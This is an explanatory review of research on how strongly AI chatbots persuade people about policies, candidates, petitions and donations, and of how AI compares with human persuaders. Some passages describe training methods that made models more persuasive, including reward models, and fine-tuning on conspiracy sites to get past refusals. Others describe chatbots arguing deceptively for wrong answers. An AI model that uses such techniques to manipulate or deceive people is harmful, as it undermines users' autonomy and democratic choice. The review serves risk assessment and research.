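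Reactions were mixed. Fortune (2025) quoted Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe, who thought OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a broader matter for society and regulators, or cover it in its usage rules. The blogger thezvi objected more strongly in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, partly because OpenAI had not even kept persuasion among its research categories, which cover capabilities it studies but does not formally track.

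Two of those research categories cover some forms of manipulation. One is the ability to carry out long tasks without human direction, including tricking people when a task requires it. The other is the ability to undermine safeguards, for example by deception. OpenAI therefore still watches for manipulation as a step towards another severe harm, such as a cyberattack, but it dropped the idea that mass persuasion could be a severe harm in itself.

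Google DeepMind accepts part of OpenAI's reasoning but reaches a different conclusion. It expects harm from manipulation to develop relatively slowly and thinks society can defend itself. It therefore argues against very costly protection for a model's weights, the files that would let someone else run it, but it still tests for manipulation and keeps a threshold. Akbulut and colleagues add that a small harm to each person could become a large one across a whole society. A rule limited to sudden catastrophes could miss such harm.

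Usage policies set rules for customers, but a company has to detect violations, usually after someone has started using the model. The policies also don't measure whether a new model is more persuasive than the last. OpenAI's framework requires tests of tracked capabilities before each major release, so when the company removed persuasion from the tracked list, it also removed the requirement to test for it, although it said it would continue to study the subject. The evidence for regular testing is stronger than the evidence for any particular threshold. Human studies can detect changes in belief, but nobody has shown how large a change would lead to harm on the scale either company has in mind.

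The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, lists manipulation as one of four severe risks that developers of the most capable models should assess. The other three are cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A company that signs the code takes on this duty even if its own framework leaves out persuasion. One developer's framework from November 2025, hosted by the research organisation METR (2025), uses the same four categories. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) also includes assessments of harmful manipulation, weapons and cyberattacks.

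According to Akbulut and colleagues, both the code and the Act define harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. A developer who only counts manipulative tactics or tests one model on another has therefore not measured those outcomes. They are also the hardest thing to measure before release, when only testers and paid participants have used the model.

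## How far one conversation moves opinions and actions

In the largest set of trials, a conversation of about nine minutes moved the average opinion on a policy by 9.4 points on a 0–100 scale. Views of well-known politicians moved less in some trials. Conversations about a petition have raised the share of people who sign it by almost 20 percentage points.

### Opinions on policies

The 9.4-point figure comes from the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which some models were much more persuasive than others. The version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released in March 2025 moved opinions by 11.8 points, compared with 10.5 for the company's larger GPT-4.5 and 9.1 for xAI's Grok-3. Llama 3.1 8B, an openly available model small enough to run on a laptop, moved them by about 6 points.

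The researchers also estimated the effect of a chatbot that used all their persuasion techniques at once. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in *Nature* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), reports an effect of 16 points on average and 26 points among people who initially disagreed. Such a chatbot was also less accurate. But someone trying to influence the public would probably still use every technique available, so 16 points may be a better guide to deliberate misuse than 9.4.

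A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinion 2.9 points (41%) more than a short static message from the same model. With GPT-4.5, the advantage was 3.6 points (52%). These figures imply that the static messages moved opinion by about 7 points and the conversations by slightly more than 10. A static message therefore had roughly two-thirds of the effect of a conversation, and it is easier to distribute because nobody has to reply to it.

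*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, reported that people who discussed a conspiracy theory with a chatbot came to believe it less. The result drew attention because conspiracy theories looked like a hard case. In comments carried by the Nigerian newspaper Vanguard, Rand explained that many political psychologists thought people ignore facts that conflict with their identities or loyalties. If facts could weaken a conspiracy belief, they might change ordinary political opinions too.

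A follow-up study found that the chatbot's arguments reduced conspiracy beliefs even when participants thought they were talking to a human expert, according to the Cornell University article *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026). This makes it less likely that participants in the original study simply deferred to the chatbot because it was an AI.

### Voters and candidates

Lin and colleagues ran their American trial about two months before the 2024 election. Their 2,306 participants each spent roughly six minutes with the Harris or the Trump chatbot. When the chatbot focused on policy, likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris and likely Harris voters moved 1.5 points towards Trump, according to Waldron. Smithsonian magazine's *Can Chatting With an A.I. Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs?* puts the second figure at more than two points.

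Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that people who already supported the chatbot's candidate became only slightly more favourable. The average effect across supporters and opponents combined was about 2 to 3 points. A campaign would therefore gain more in these ratings by sending its chatbot to the other side's voters than to its own.

The effects were much larger in Canada and Poland. In the week before Canada's federal election of April 2025, 1,530 voters talked to a chatbot that supported either the Liberal leader, Mark Carney, or the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre. In the two weeks before Poland's presidential election that May, 2,118 voters talked to one that supported either the centrist Rafał Trzaskowski or the right-wing Karol Nawrocki. In both countries, people who had opposed the chatbot's candidate moved about 10 points toward that candidate.

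A smaller trial in Massachusetts produced the largest shift. About 500 people discussed a proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, and their opinions moved by roughly 10 to 14 points. The shifts may have differed between trials because most Americans already had firm views of Trump and Harris, while fewer people in Massachusetts had thought much about psychedelics. The time left before the vote cannot explain the differences in any simple way. Canadians talked to the chatbot just before voting, when most had presumably had time to decide, and still moved further than Americans who talked to it two months before their election.

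On the separate question of how they would vote, about one respondent in 25 changed their answer in the United States, and about one in ten in Canada and Poland. In the United States, the Harris chatbot won over more participants (one in 21) than the Trump chatbot (one in 35), according to Wilkins in *AI Is Incredibly Good at Changing Voters’ Minds, New Research Finds*.

Far more people changed their ratings than their intended vote. Lisa Argyle, a political scientist who did not take part in the research, suggests a reason in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. She thinks the chatbots made people feel warmer towards the opposing candidate without changing how they saw their own. A Trump supporter, for example, could come to dislike Harris less but still prefer Trump.

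### Signatures, money and effort

For the petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 14,779 UK adults and used recent models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each participant discussed one of eight real petitions, on causes such as animal welfare and democratic reform, for about seven minutes. In the first study, the conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points compared with a neutral chat. The second study mostly used prompts designed to get people to act, and the increase was 19.7 points.

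The new prompts probably explain only part of that difference. Both studies included the same prompt instructing the model to give information about the issue. That prompt raised signing by about 12 points in the first study and 16 in the second, so something else must also have changed, perhaps the participants or the mix of models.

The conversations also affected money and effort, but less strikingly:

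- Participants gave an average of 8 pence more of a bonus payment to the organisation behind the petition, or 12 pence more when the bonus was between £2 and £4.
- They were 11.3 percentage points more likely to leave a donation with that organisation when they could switch it to another charity. In the second study, a similar choice showed a rise of 6.1 points.
- They clicked a screen 2.3 more times, out of a possible 100, to earn extra money for the organisation. This effect was no longer statistically significant when the researchers excluded a petition on child poverty.

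Signing took a minute and cost nothing, so these results say little about actions that demand more, such as volunteering every week.

The effect on support for a petition was not significantly correlated with the effect on signing it in either study. The correlation, which can range from −1 to 1, was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first study and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second.

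These results don't rule out a moderate link between attitude change and signing. With only eight strategies, a correlation would have to reach about 0.7 to be statistically significant, and with 15 combinations about 0.5. The strategies also increased signing by fairly similar amounts, from 16.2 to 23.7 points, which makes any pattern harder to detect. But the strategy that gave information about the issue was among the best at changing attitudes and the worst at producing signatures.

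Further analysis found that attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing increased mainly among those who already had. The two outcomes seem to have diverged because the chatbot persuaded the first group and mobilised the second. A study that measured only attitudes would miss most of the effect on existing supporters, who already largely agreed but had not yet signed.

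### Influence without an instruction to persuade

In all these experiments, researchers told the chatbot to change people's minds or behaviour. Most people use chatbots for other reasons, such as looking something up, but the answers may still influence them.

In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,912 Americans. Each participant read summaries of two events, the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and the student protests of 1968 that led to the first ethnic studies departments. Some read text from Wikipedia. Others read summaries by GPT-4o, which the researchers had told to write as a historian and teacher but had given no political instruction. All the summaries were factually accurate.

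Participants then gave their opinions on related questions, such as when strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal). Readers of Wikipedia averaged 3.47 and readers of GPT-4o averaged 3.57. The 0.1 difference equals 2.5 points on a 0–100 scale. When the researchers told GPT-4o to give its summaries a liberal slant, the average rose to 3.67, so the ordinary summaries had about half the effect of the liberal ones. When they told it to use a conservative slant, the average fell to 3.36.

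The evidence that the ordinary summaries shifted opinions is weaker than the evidence for the liberal ones. When Shu and colleagues analyzed liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, they found no significant effect of the ordinary summaries in any group. The comparison also uses Wikipedia as its baseline, so if its articles on these events lean slightly conservative, a balanced summary would have appeared to push readers to the left. A press release, AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias*, suggests that such modest effects could compound in people who often ask chatbots for facts. That is possible, but the experiment covered only a single sitting and did not test it.

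Influence of this kind is not necessarily bad, since people should sometimes change their minds when they learn more. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes a way to judge it without deciding which political opinions are right. It compares a chatbot's influence with that of deliberative polls, in which a representative sample of citizens reads balanced material, discusses it in small groups and questions competing experts. Organisers record participants' opinions before and after. If a chatbot moves people in the same direction as this process, its influence is more likely to be the kind informed people would accept.

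The researchers took 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls, on subjects including taxes, energy, voting rules and AI. They then asked 4,088 people to discuss some of these proposals with one of six models, or to chat about travel as a control. The researchers did not tell the models to persuade anyone. About 44% of those who discussed the proposals said afterwards that the conversation had changed their views. Where the deliberative polls had raised support for a proposal, discussing it with AI tended to raise support too, but the travel conversations showed no such pattern.

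One difference from group discussion was that the deliberative polls narrowed the average gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on a 0–10 scale, while the AI conversations left it almost unchanged. This may be because people in a deliberative poll have to listen to fellow citizens who disagree with them, and a person alone with a chatbot does not. Hewitt and colleagues also caution that a chatbot might move opinion in the same direction as deliberation through a quite different process. Their results are somewhat reassuring about the default behavior of six models, but don't apply to a model that someone has instructed to take a side.

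### Comparison with political advertising

Advertising is a useful standard for judging these effects because campaigns spend heavily on it. Vargiu and Nai consider it realistic to estimate that political advertisements shift people's choice of candidate by less than one percentage point. The 3.9-point movement among Trump voters was roughly four times the effect of advertisements tested during the 2016 and 2020 elections. Advertisements have a larger effect on policy issues, where professionally made videos move opinion by about 4.5 points on average. The typical effect in the British experiments, 9.4 points, is about twice that.

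These ratios compare different people, questions and years. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested both methods in one experiment. They recruited 12,988 people in August 2025 for a study of two issues. On immigration, some participants watched a 30- to 60-second campaign video arguing that illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. Others discussed the same proposal with Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 or Grok 4. A control group watched a video unrelated to politics.

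The campaign video raised the share of people who supported the proposal by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3. All four models outperformed the video. This is the best available comparison because participants were randomly assigned to treatments. However, the video lasted a minute at most, while the typical conversation had seven turns and 614 words from the chatbot. The result shows that a conversation persuades more than an advertisement, but it may not persuade more per minute.

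The second comparison is less reliable because a technical fault replaced the campaign video with a blank page. The chatbots argued against raising the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour and increased opposition by 13.6 points. For the video, Chen and colleagues used the 9.7-point effect from their earlier experiment. They then gave more weight to the earlier participants who resembled the new ones, which reduced the figure to 5.9. The chatbots had the larger effect either way, by 7.7 points with that adjustment and 3.9 without it.

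The earlier experiment used an older model, Claude 3.5, and found no significant difference between AI and human-made messages. Chen and colleagues conclude that general improvements in AI have made the models more persuasive. Their second study, in November 2025, tested newer models on 6,157 people, but it included no advertisement, and the chatbots always argued against the participant's existing view, which they had not done before. The effects were 18.7 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 15.6 for GPT-5, 14.7 for Gemini 3 and 11.8 for Grok 4. Because the design changed, these figures can't show whether the new models were more persuasive than the old ones.

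The table compares the main results. Effects in points are changes on a rating scale, and effects in percentage points (pp) are changes in the share of people.

| Study | Model | Published | Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | GPT-4o (March 2025) | 2025 | Agreement with a policy, 0–100 | 11.8 points |
| Lin and colleagues, US | Several | 2025 | Candidate preference, 0–100 | Trump voters 3.9 points, Harris voters 1.5 |
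| Lin and colleagues, Canada and Poland | Several | 2025 | Candidate preference among opponents, 0–100 | About 10 points |
| Chen and colleagues | Average of four | March 2026 | Support for lower tuition fees | 20.3 pp (video: 13.5) |
| Chen and colleagues | Average of four | March 2026 | Opposition to a $15 minimum wage | 13.6 pp (video, adjusted: 5.9) |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Several, including Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | Signing a petition | 12.8 and 19.7 pp |
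| Shu and colleagues | GPT-4o, not told to persuade | March 2026 | Liberal opinion, 1–5, compared with Wikipedia | 0.1 points |
| Hewitt and colleagues | Six models, not told to persuade | 2026 | Views on 65 proposals, 0–10 | Shifts similar in direction to deliberative polls |

### What a shift of 10 points means

A person who shifts by 10 points usually holds the same opinion a little less firmly. But an average shift of 10 points may mean that a few people shifted a lot and the rest didn't shift.

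The effect on a vote depends on how many people start near the middle of the scale. Suppose a policy's opponents are spread evenly between 0 and 50, and a chatbot moves each of them up by 10 points. Those who started between 40 and 50 cross the midpoint, so a fifth of the opponents become supporters. In Canada and Poland, about one person in ten changed their voting intention when opinions moved by about 10 points, but the same movement could change more or fewer voting intentions elsewhere.

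An election result also depends on how many people talk to the chatbot. Suppose a million voters are split evenly between two candidates, and one campaign gets 5% of its opponent's supporters, or 25,000 people, to talk to the chatbot. If one in ten of them switches, as in Canada and Poland, the campaign gains 2,500 votes and its opponent loses 2,500, so the campaign leads by 5,000 votes, or half a percentage point. At the American rate of one in 25, it would lead by 2,000 votes, or a fifth of a point.

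Either lead could decide a very close election. But the calculation assumes that people vote as they said they would and that the effect lasts until election day. In the American trial, only about a third of the effect remained after a month. The calculation also assumes that 25,000 opposing voters agree to talk to a campaign's chatbot. Ethan Porter, a political scientist quoted by Smithsonian magazine, expects that getting people to do so will be very hard outside an experiment. If only 2,500 agreed, the lead would shrink to 500 votes even at the higher rate.

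## Whether AI persuades better than people do

In more recent experiments with live conversations, AI has been more persuasive than ordinary people, champion debaters and professional fundraisers. Early studies had suggested that AI and people were about equally persuasive.

### The early studies

Hölbling and colleagues published their meta-analysis in December 2025, but their search ended that May. They screened 112 records and kept only seven studies, often because the others lacked a proper comparison between AI and human persuaders. These studies had 17,422 participants and supplied the 12 comparisons. On average, AI was more persuasive than people by a Hedges' *g* of 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.048 to 0.093. On a 0–100 scale with a standard deviation of 28 points, that is an AI lead of about half a point, with an interval from a human lead of 1.3 points to an AI lead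 of 2.6.

The individual results varied a lot. Hölbling and colleagues estimated that about three-quarters of the variation came from real differences between the studies and the rest from chance. AI therefore probably persuaded better than people in some settings and worse in others.

Static messages may have pulled the average towards zero. Seven of the 12 comparisons used them, and five of those seven used texts of under 200 words. A person can take time over a short text, and an AI system writing one cannot answer the reader's objections or give much more information than a person would. When the researchers analysed format, model and subject together, AI's performance relative to people was 0.49 standard deviations lower with static messages than in conversation. When they analysed format alone, format made no significant difference.

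The average in the meta-analysis probably also understates what current models can do, because it includes older models. Five comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and none used a model newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic's tests in 2024 found that newer models were more persuasive than older ones, but the meta-analysis itself does not show this pattern. In its combined analysis, GPT-3 models did better against people than GPT-4 models did.

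That odd result may be due to chance, because the researchers estimated five influences from only 12 comparisons. The influences also overlap, since every comparison with a GPT-3 model used static messages and every comparison with a Claude model used conversations. GPT-4 appeared in both formats, but its static messages were about health and its conversations were about politics. Nobody can tell from these studies how much of the parity came from old models and how much from the format.

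### Persuaders with money at stake

Human persuaders in early studies often gained nothing by succeeding. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, gave them a reason to try. (An earlier version of this study was one of the seven in the meta-analysis.)

The researchers gave 888 people a quiz of ten questions, each with two possible answers, and paid them for choosing correctly. A fifth of them took the quiz alone. The rest chatted about each question with a partner, either another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These quiz takers knew that their partner could be a human or an AI and might not be helpful. For each question, the software chose at random whether the partner should argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Human partners earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they had argued for.

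Quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for human persuaders. Claude's lead was 3.5 percentage points when it argued for the right answer and 10.3 when it argued for the wrong one. People followed human persuaders 85% of the time when they argued for the right answer, which left Claude little room to do better. The difference in Claude's lead therefore doesn't necessarily mean that it is better suited to deception than to honest argument.

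Claude also changed people's quiz accuracy more than human persuaders did, whether it argued for right or wrong answers. Compared with people who took the quiz alone, participants were 12.2 percentage points more accurate when Claude argued for the right answer and 7.8 points more accurate when a human did. They were 15.1 points less accurate when Claude argued for the wrong answer and 7.8 points less accurate when a human did.

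Claude began the quiz about 13 percentage points ahead of the human persuaders, but its lead shrank by about one point with each question, which would leave it roughly 4 points ahead by the tenth. The decline was clear only when Claude argued for wrong answers. People who stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued against it were less likely to follow its advice afterwards, but the same experience with a human persuader made no significant difference. Liu and colleagues suggest that people learned to discount the AI after seeing that it was unreliable. If so, a trial with one short conversation may overstate the advantage a deceptive chatbot would have over human persuaders with repeated use.

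A second experiment used DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, and found no significant overall advantage over humans. DeepSeek did better only when it argued for the wrong answer, persuading people 34.7% of the time, compared with 28.2% for humans. This comparison is weaker because the human results came from the first experiment, and the researchers did not randomly assign people between the two experiments. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that every AI model persuades better than people do.

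The human persuaders in the first experiment wrote an average of 14 words per question, compared with 70 for Claude. They had an incentive, but they were not selected for skill or given time to prepare.

### The contest with experts

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI against expert humans, who were much stronger opponents. They ran four studies between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. The first three studies covered ten UK policies, such as keeping the monarchy, raising the state pension age and banning social media for under-16s. The AI persuaders included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers told the models to focus on giving information, the most effective strategy in the 2025 experiments.

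The weakest human opponents were 132 Prolific workers from a sample representative of the UK. They earned £12 an hour, with a £10 bonus for the top tenth, and had no chance to prepare.

To find better persuaders among ordinary people, the researchers ran a separate tournament over three weeks. In four rounds, 1,154 Prolific workers tried to persuade 2,634 other people in 9,475 conversations, and the best performers in each round advanced. The researchers invited about the top tenth to the main contest, and 87 took part. These selected laypeople earned £24 an hour and competed for prizes of £1,000, £750, £500 and £250. They also received a bonus for each conversation of £15 multiplied by their effectiveness relative to the AI. The average bonus was about £8.

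The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and they included four world champions and 11 continental champions. They voted on which policy positions to argue, so the contest used the ones they expected to defend best. The researchers gave them three weeks' notice and paid them £30 an hour for an average of eight hours of research each. The debaters held about five practice conversations each and could win the same prizes and bonuses as the selected laypeople.

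The researchers also hired 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, at £140 an hour. The median canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations over their career. They had a week's notice and could win the same four prizes, but had no paid preparation, no practice on the platform and no bonus for each conversation.

The table gives each group's effect compared with the neutral control conversation and the AI's lead over that group. All figures are in points on the 0–100 agreement scale, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

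| Human persuaders | Number | Effect against control | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 (3.3 to 6.1) | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | 7.2 (5.8 to 8.7) | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 (5.4 to 8.5) | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 (6.8 to 9.7) | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Coached elite debaters | 43 | 9.7 (7.7 to 11.8) | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |

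Every group changed people's minds, but AI was more effective than all of them. The tournament winners were 2.5 points more effective than random laypeople. The debaters were only about a point ahead of the tournament winners, and the confidence intervals of those two groups overlap considerably. Years of competitive debating seem to have made the debaters little more persuasive than capable amateurs. This may be because debaters train to persuade judges, who may respond to different things than the public does.

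The canvassers' result is harder to interpret. They were less persuasive than the selected laypeople, but they had never used the platform, and arguing about policies such as the return of museum objects is very different from asking for donations.

#### Coaching the debaters

People have become better at board games after exposure to AI systems that beat the best human players. To test whether the same was true of persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues invited the debaters back for coaching. Forty-three returned for two four-hour sessions, where they could chat with the AI, read its instructions and see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person. They could also pick any point in those conversations and see what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they argued the same issues again with new participants.

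The coached debaters wrote messages that were 19% longer but only 1.0 point more persuasive than before. The confidence interval for this improvement ran from −0.5 to 2.5, so the coaching may have had no effect. The AI's lead shrank from 6.0 points in the first study to 4.1 in the second. The 6.0 is larger than the 4.6 in the table because the table uses the AI's average across three studies. The lead fell by 1.9 points, more than the debaters' measured improvement, so coaching may not account for all of the drop.

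These results are evidence that brief training is not enough, but they don't rule out training in general. The debaters got no feedback on how persuasive they had been until they used the coaching tool. Eight hours is also very little compared with the almost nine years they had spent, on average, in competitive debating. A person who practised for months and received a score after every conversation might improve more, but nobody in this study did that.

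#### Looking for an exceptional human

A group average could hide a few people who were more persuasive than the AI, so the researchers estimated a separate effect for each human persuader in the first two studies. This produced 318 estimates for 275 people, because the 43 returning debaters each had one estimate from before coaching and one from after. The highest estimate, for a coached debater, was 9.9 points, below the AI's average of 13.9.

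Most people held between about 8 and 25 conversations, so an outstanding score could easily have been luck. The researchers therefore adjusted each estimate towards the average for that person's group, which makes extreme results less likely. Without this adjustment, three of the 318 estimates were significantly higher than the AI's, but chance would have produced about 16 such results even if everybody had been as persuasive as the AI. One of these people could still have been an exceptional persuader, since they held too few conversations for the researchers to identify one reliably. The data give no sign of one, though, and suggest that people within each group differed surprisingly little.

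The AI also led on all ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Its lead was larger among people who began with a low opinion of the policy (8.7 points) than among those who already liked it (3.7). Part of that difference may be a ceiling effect. The lead was also somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue beforehand.

### Raising money for charity

The fourth study gave canvassers a task much closer to their usual work. The fundraising firm AppcoUK had collected £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. Eighteen of its canvassers, again earning £140 an hour, tried to persuade participants to give to the same charity. They competed against Claude Opus 4.6, which the researchers had instructed to explain what an individual donation achieves. After a conversation of about ten minutes, each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus.

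In results Hackenburg and colleagues released in June 2026, the canvassers raised giving by an average of 6.4 pence per person compared with a neutral chat, and the AI raised it by 17.2 pence. The difference of 10.8 pence had a confidence interval of 6.4 to 15.1 pence. The share of people who gave anything was 6.0 percentage points higher after talking to the AI, and those who gave also gave more.

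According to the June paper, the AI was nearly three times as effective as the canvassers. This ratio is much less certain than the difference in pence, because the interval for the canvassers' effect ran from 0.0 to 12.8. The ratio would be very large if the true effect were near the bottom of that range, but the AI may have been less than twice as effective if it were near the top.

The donation result makes it less likely that AI is better than people only at changing ratings on a scale, a possibility the petition experiments had left open. AI also did better at raising donations, which cost participants money, although the amounts were small and the researchers could no longer detect an effect on giving months later.

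Participants rated the AI as more empathetic, more enjoyable to talk to, and better at making arguments than the experienced fundraising canvassers. These ratings come from typed conversations, however, in which the canvassers typed more slowly than the AI and couldn't use their voices or facial expressions.

### Typing to strangers

Hackenburg and colleagues first called their paper *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. The version of 9 November 2026 narrows the title to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* and restricts its conclusion in the same way. The change matters because the study limited the experts to text chat, which is an unusual medium for some of them. Canvassers normally work by voice or in person, where they can hear hesitation, see a person's reaction and adjust before the person has finished speaking.

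The rules of the chat slowed people down further. Human persuaders could not paste text, and they could not start typing while they waited for a reply, so they had to write every message from scratch. A campaign worker who texts voters can prepare answers in advance and would lose less time than the people in this study did.

The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers made it write as slowly and as briefly as a person. This is a good reason to doubt that AI argues better than a champion debater word for word. It is a weaker objection to the claim that AI is more persuasive in practice, because a chatbot in ordinary use doesn't have to wait a minute and a half before it answers. The claim that AI persuades better is strongest when it means that AI gets a better result from a typed conversation that lasts about as many minutes.

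All the human persuaders were also strangers to the people they talked to. Someone deciding whether to have a vaccine or how to vote may listen to a doctor, relative or friend partly because of years of trust. The revised paper includes the caveat that AI's advantage may not extend to persuaders whom the audience already knows. The contest therefore suggests that a chatbot could replace a stranger who sends messages for a campaign, but it provides little evidence about whether one could replace a neighbour who knocks on the door.

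A spoken contest might be closer. Speech would remove much of the AI's speed advantage, because nobody can listen to 300 words as fast as they can appear on a screen. It might also let people use tone and rapport, though Hackenburg and colleagues mention two findings that suggest the benefit may be limited. In one study, political messages were only slightly more persuasive as video than as text. In another, high-quality, non-judgemental listening during video conversations did not make the conversations more persuasive. Neither finding shows how a skilled canvasser would do against an AI that also speaks.

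## What makes a chatbot persuasive

A chatbot might persuade people because of its size, its training, its instructions or the information it has about them. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned participants to conversations that differed in all of these ways to estimate how much each one added to persuasion. The table gives their main estimates in points on the 0–100 agreement scale.

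| Change to the chatbot | Effect without it | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's newer post-training of GPT-4o | 8.6 | 3.5 |
| Reward model added to open models | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Ten times more computing power in training (predicted) | 10.6 | 1.6 |
| Reward model added to proprietary models | 9.8 | 0.6 |
| Information about the participant | 8.5 | 0.4 |

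### Training a model to persuade

Hackenburg and colleagues tried two kinds of post-training for persuasion. In one, the chatbot learned to imitate the most persuasive conversations from their first study. The other used a reward model, a second AI model that predicts how far a reply will move the listener's opinion. They trained the reward model on 56,283 earlier conversations whose outcomes they knew. At each turn the chatbot drafted 12 or 20 replies, the reward model scored them, and the participant saw only the highest-scoring one.

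Imitation added only 0.3 points, which could easily be chance. The reward model added 2.3 points to the open models, which anyone can download and modify. The paper's headline figure for post-training is a gain of up to 51%. The reward model came close to that with Llama 3.1 8B, the model small enough to run on a laptop, raising its effect from about 6 points to about 9. Llama was then at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so a group without much computing power could build a chatbot as persuasive as a leading company's model from the year before.

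Proprietary models gained much less from the reward model. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more consistent replies, so the reward model has less variation to choose from. But companies' own ordinary post-training can make a model much more persuasive. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version in a direct comparison, although the two were thought to be the same size. The researchers could not see what OpenAI had changed, and the gain may have been a side effect of training for some other purpose.

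Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, had more success with imitation. They trained a version of Llama 3.1 8B in three stages and tested the texts it wrote after each one:

1. They trained it on conspiracy websites, because it otherwise refused to write persuasively.
2. They trained it to imitate arguments from Anthropic's 2024 persuasion study.
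3. They showed it pairs of arguments for the same claim and trained it to favour the one that had moved readers further. This method is called preference optimisation.

Each of the 835 American participants read texts on ten political issues, such as statehood for Washington, DC and Puerto Rico. Texts from the first stage moved their ratings by an average of 0.10 scale points, compared with 0.18 for the second stage, 0.19 for the third and 0.06 for neutral texts. The second stage produced a clear gain of 0.30 standard deviations, and the third produced no detectable further gain.

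The two studies may disagree about imitation because they started from different models. In the 2025 experiments, the comparison model could already hold a conversation and had instructions to persuade, so imitation had to improve on a competent persuader. Dalmiere and colleagues started from a model that had just learned to write like a conspiracy website, and in the second stage it may mainly have learned to argue a case. Preference optimisation then reused the same Anthropic arguments, so the model may have had little left to learn from them. Their study was also much smaller, used only static messages and was not preregistered.

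### Prompting

The models in the 2025 experiments moved opinion by 8.3 points when given a basic prompt to be as persuasive as possible. When prompted to present plenty of facts and evidence, they moved it by 10.6 points, or 27% more. The next-best prompt beat the basic one by only 1.4 points.

Some prompts based on established persuasion techniques did worse than the basic instruction. These included moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the participant's views first. Human canvassers have changed minds with deep canvassing, so the technique may depend on a human doing the listening, or current models may be bad at it. A chatbot that spends half of a nine-minute conversation asking questions also has less time to argue.

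### Model size

Hackenburg and colleagues measured a model's size by the computing power used to pre-train it. Each tenfold increase was associated with a rise of 1.6 points in persuasive effect. The rise was 1.8 points among the open models, which the researchers had all post-trained in the same way. It was 0.3 points among proprietary models, with an interval from −1.2 to 1.9, probably because each company's post-training obscured any effect of size.

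Whether size matters less than training or prompting depends on which models are compared. The largest model tested used more than 10,000 times as much computing power as the smallest, which at 1.6 points per tenfold increase makes a difference of over 6 points. But a company that already has a leading model would need ten times the computing power to gain another 1.6 points, if the trend continues beyond the models tested, and it could gain more by rewriting the prompt.

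### Personal information

Many people worry about AI personalising its persuasion, partly because of the publicity around Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that claimed to have targeted individual voters in 2016. Hackenburg and colleagues tested personalisation in several ways. In the simplest, the chatbot's prompt included the participant's first rating and a written explanation of it. More elaborate versions added nine details, such as age, party and trust in AI, and used them in training or in choosing replies. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points, and no version added more than one point.

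*On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict this. Dalmiere and colleagues describe it as a study in which GPT-4 or a human tried to persuade each of 900 people. GPT-4 succeeded 64.4% of the time when it had personal information. Its odds of success were 81.2% higher than those of a human persuader without such information. These are probably the same result, because a success rate of 64.4% means odds of 1.81 to 1.

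The 81.2% figure compares an AI that had personal information with a human who had none, so it combines the benefit of the information with any advantage GPT-4 had over people in general. The 0.43-point figure compares AI with AI, so it isolates the effect of the information. The 2025 experiments also had many more participants, enough to measure a small effect precisely. Salvi and colleagues provide good evidence that a well-informed chatbot can beat an uninformed person, but the 81.2% figure doesn't show that the personal information was the reason.

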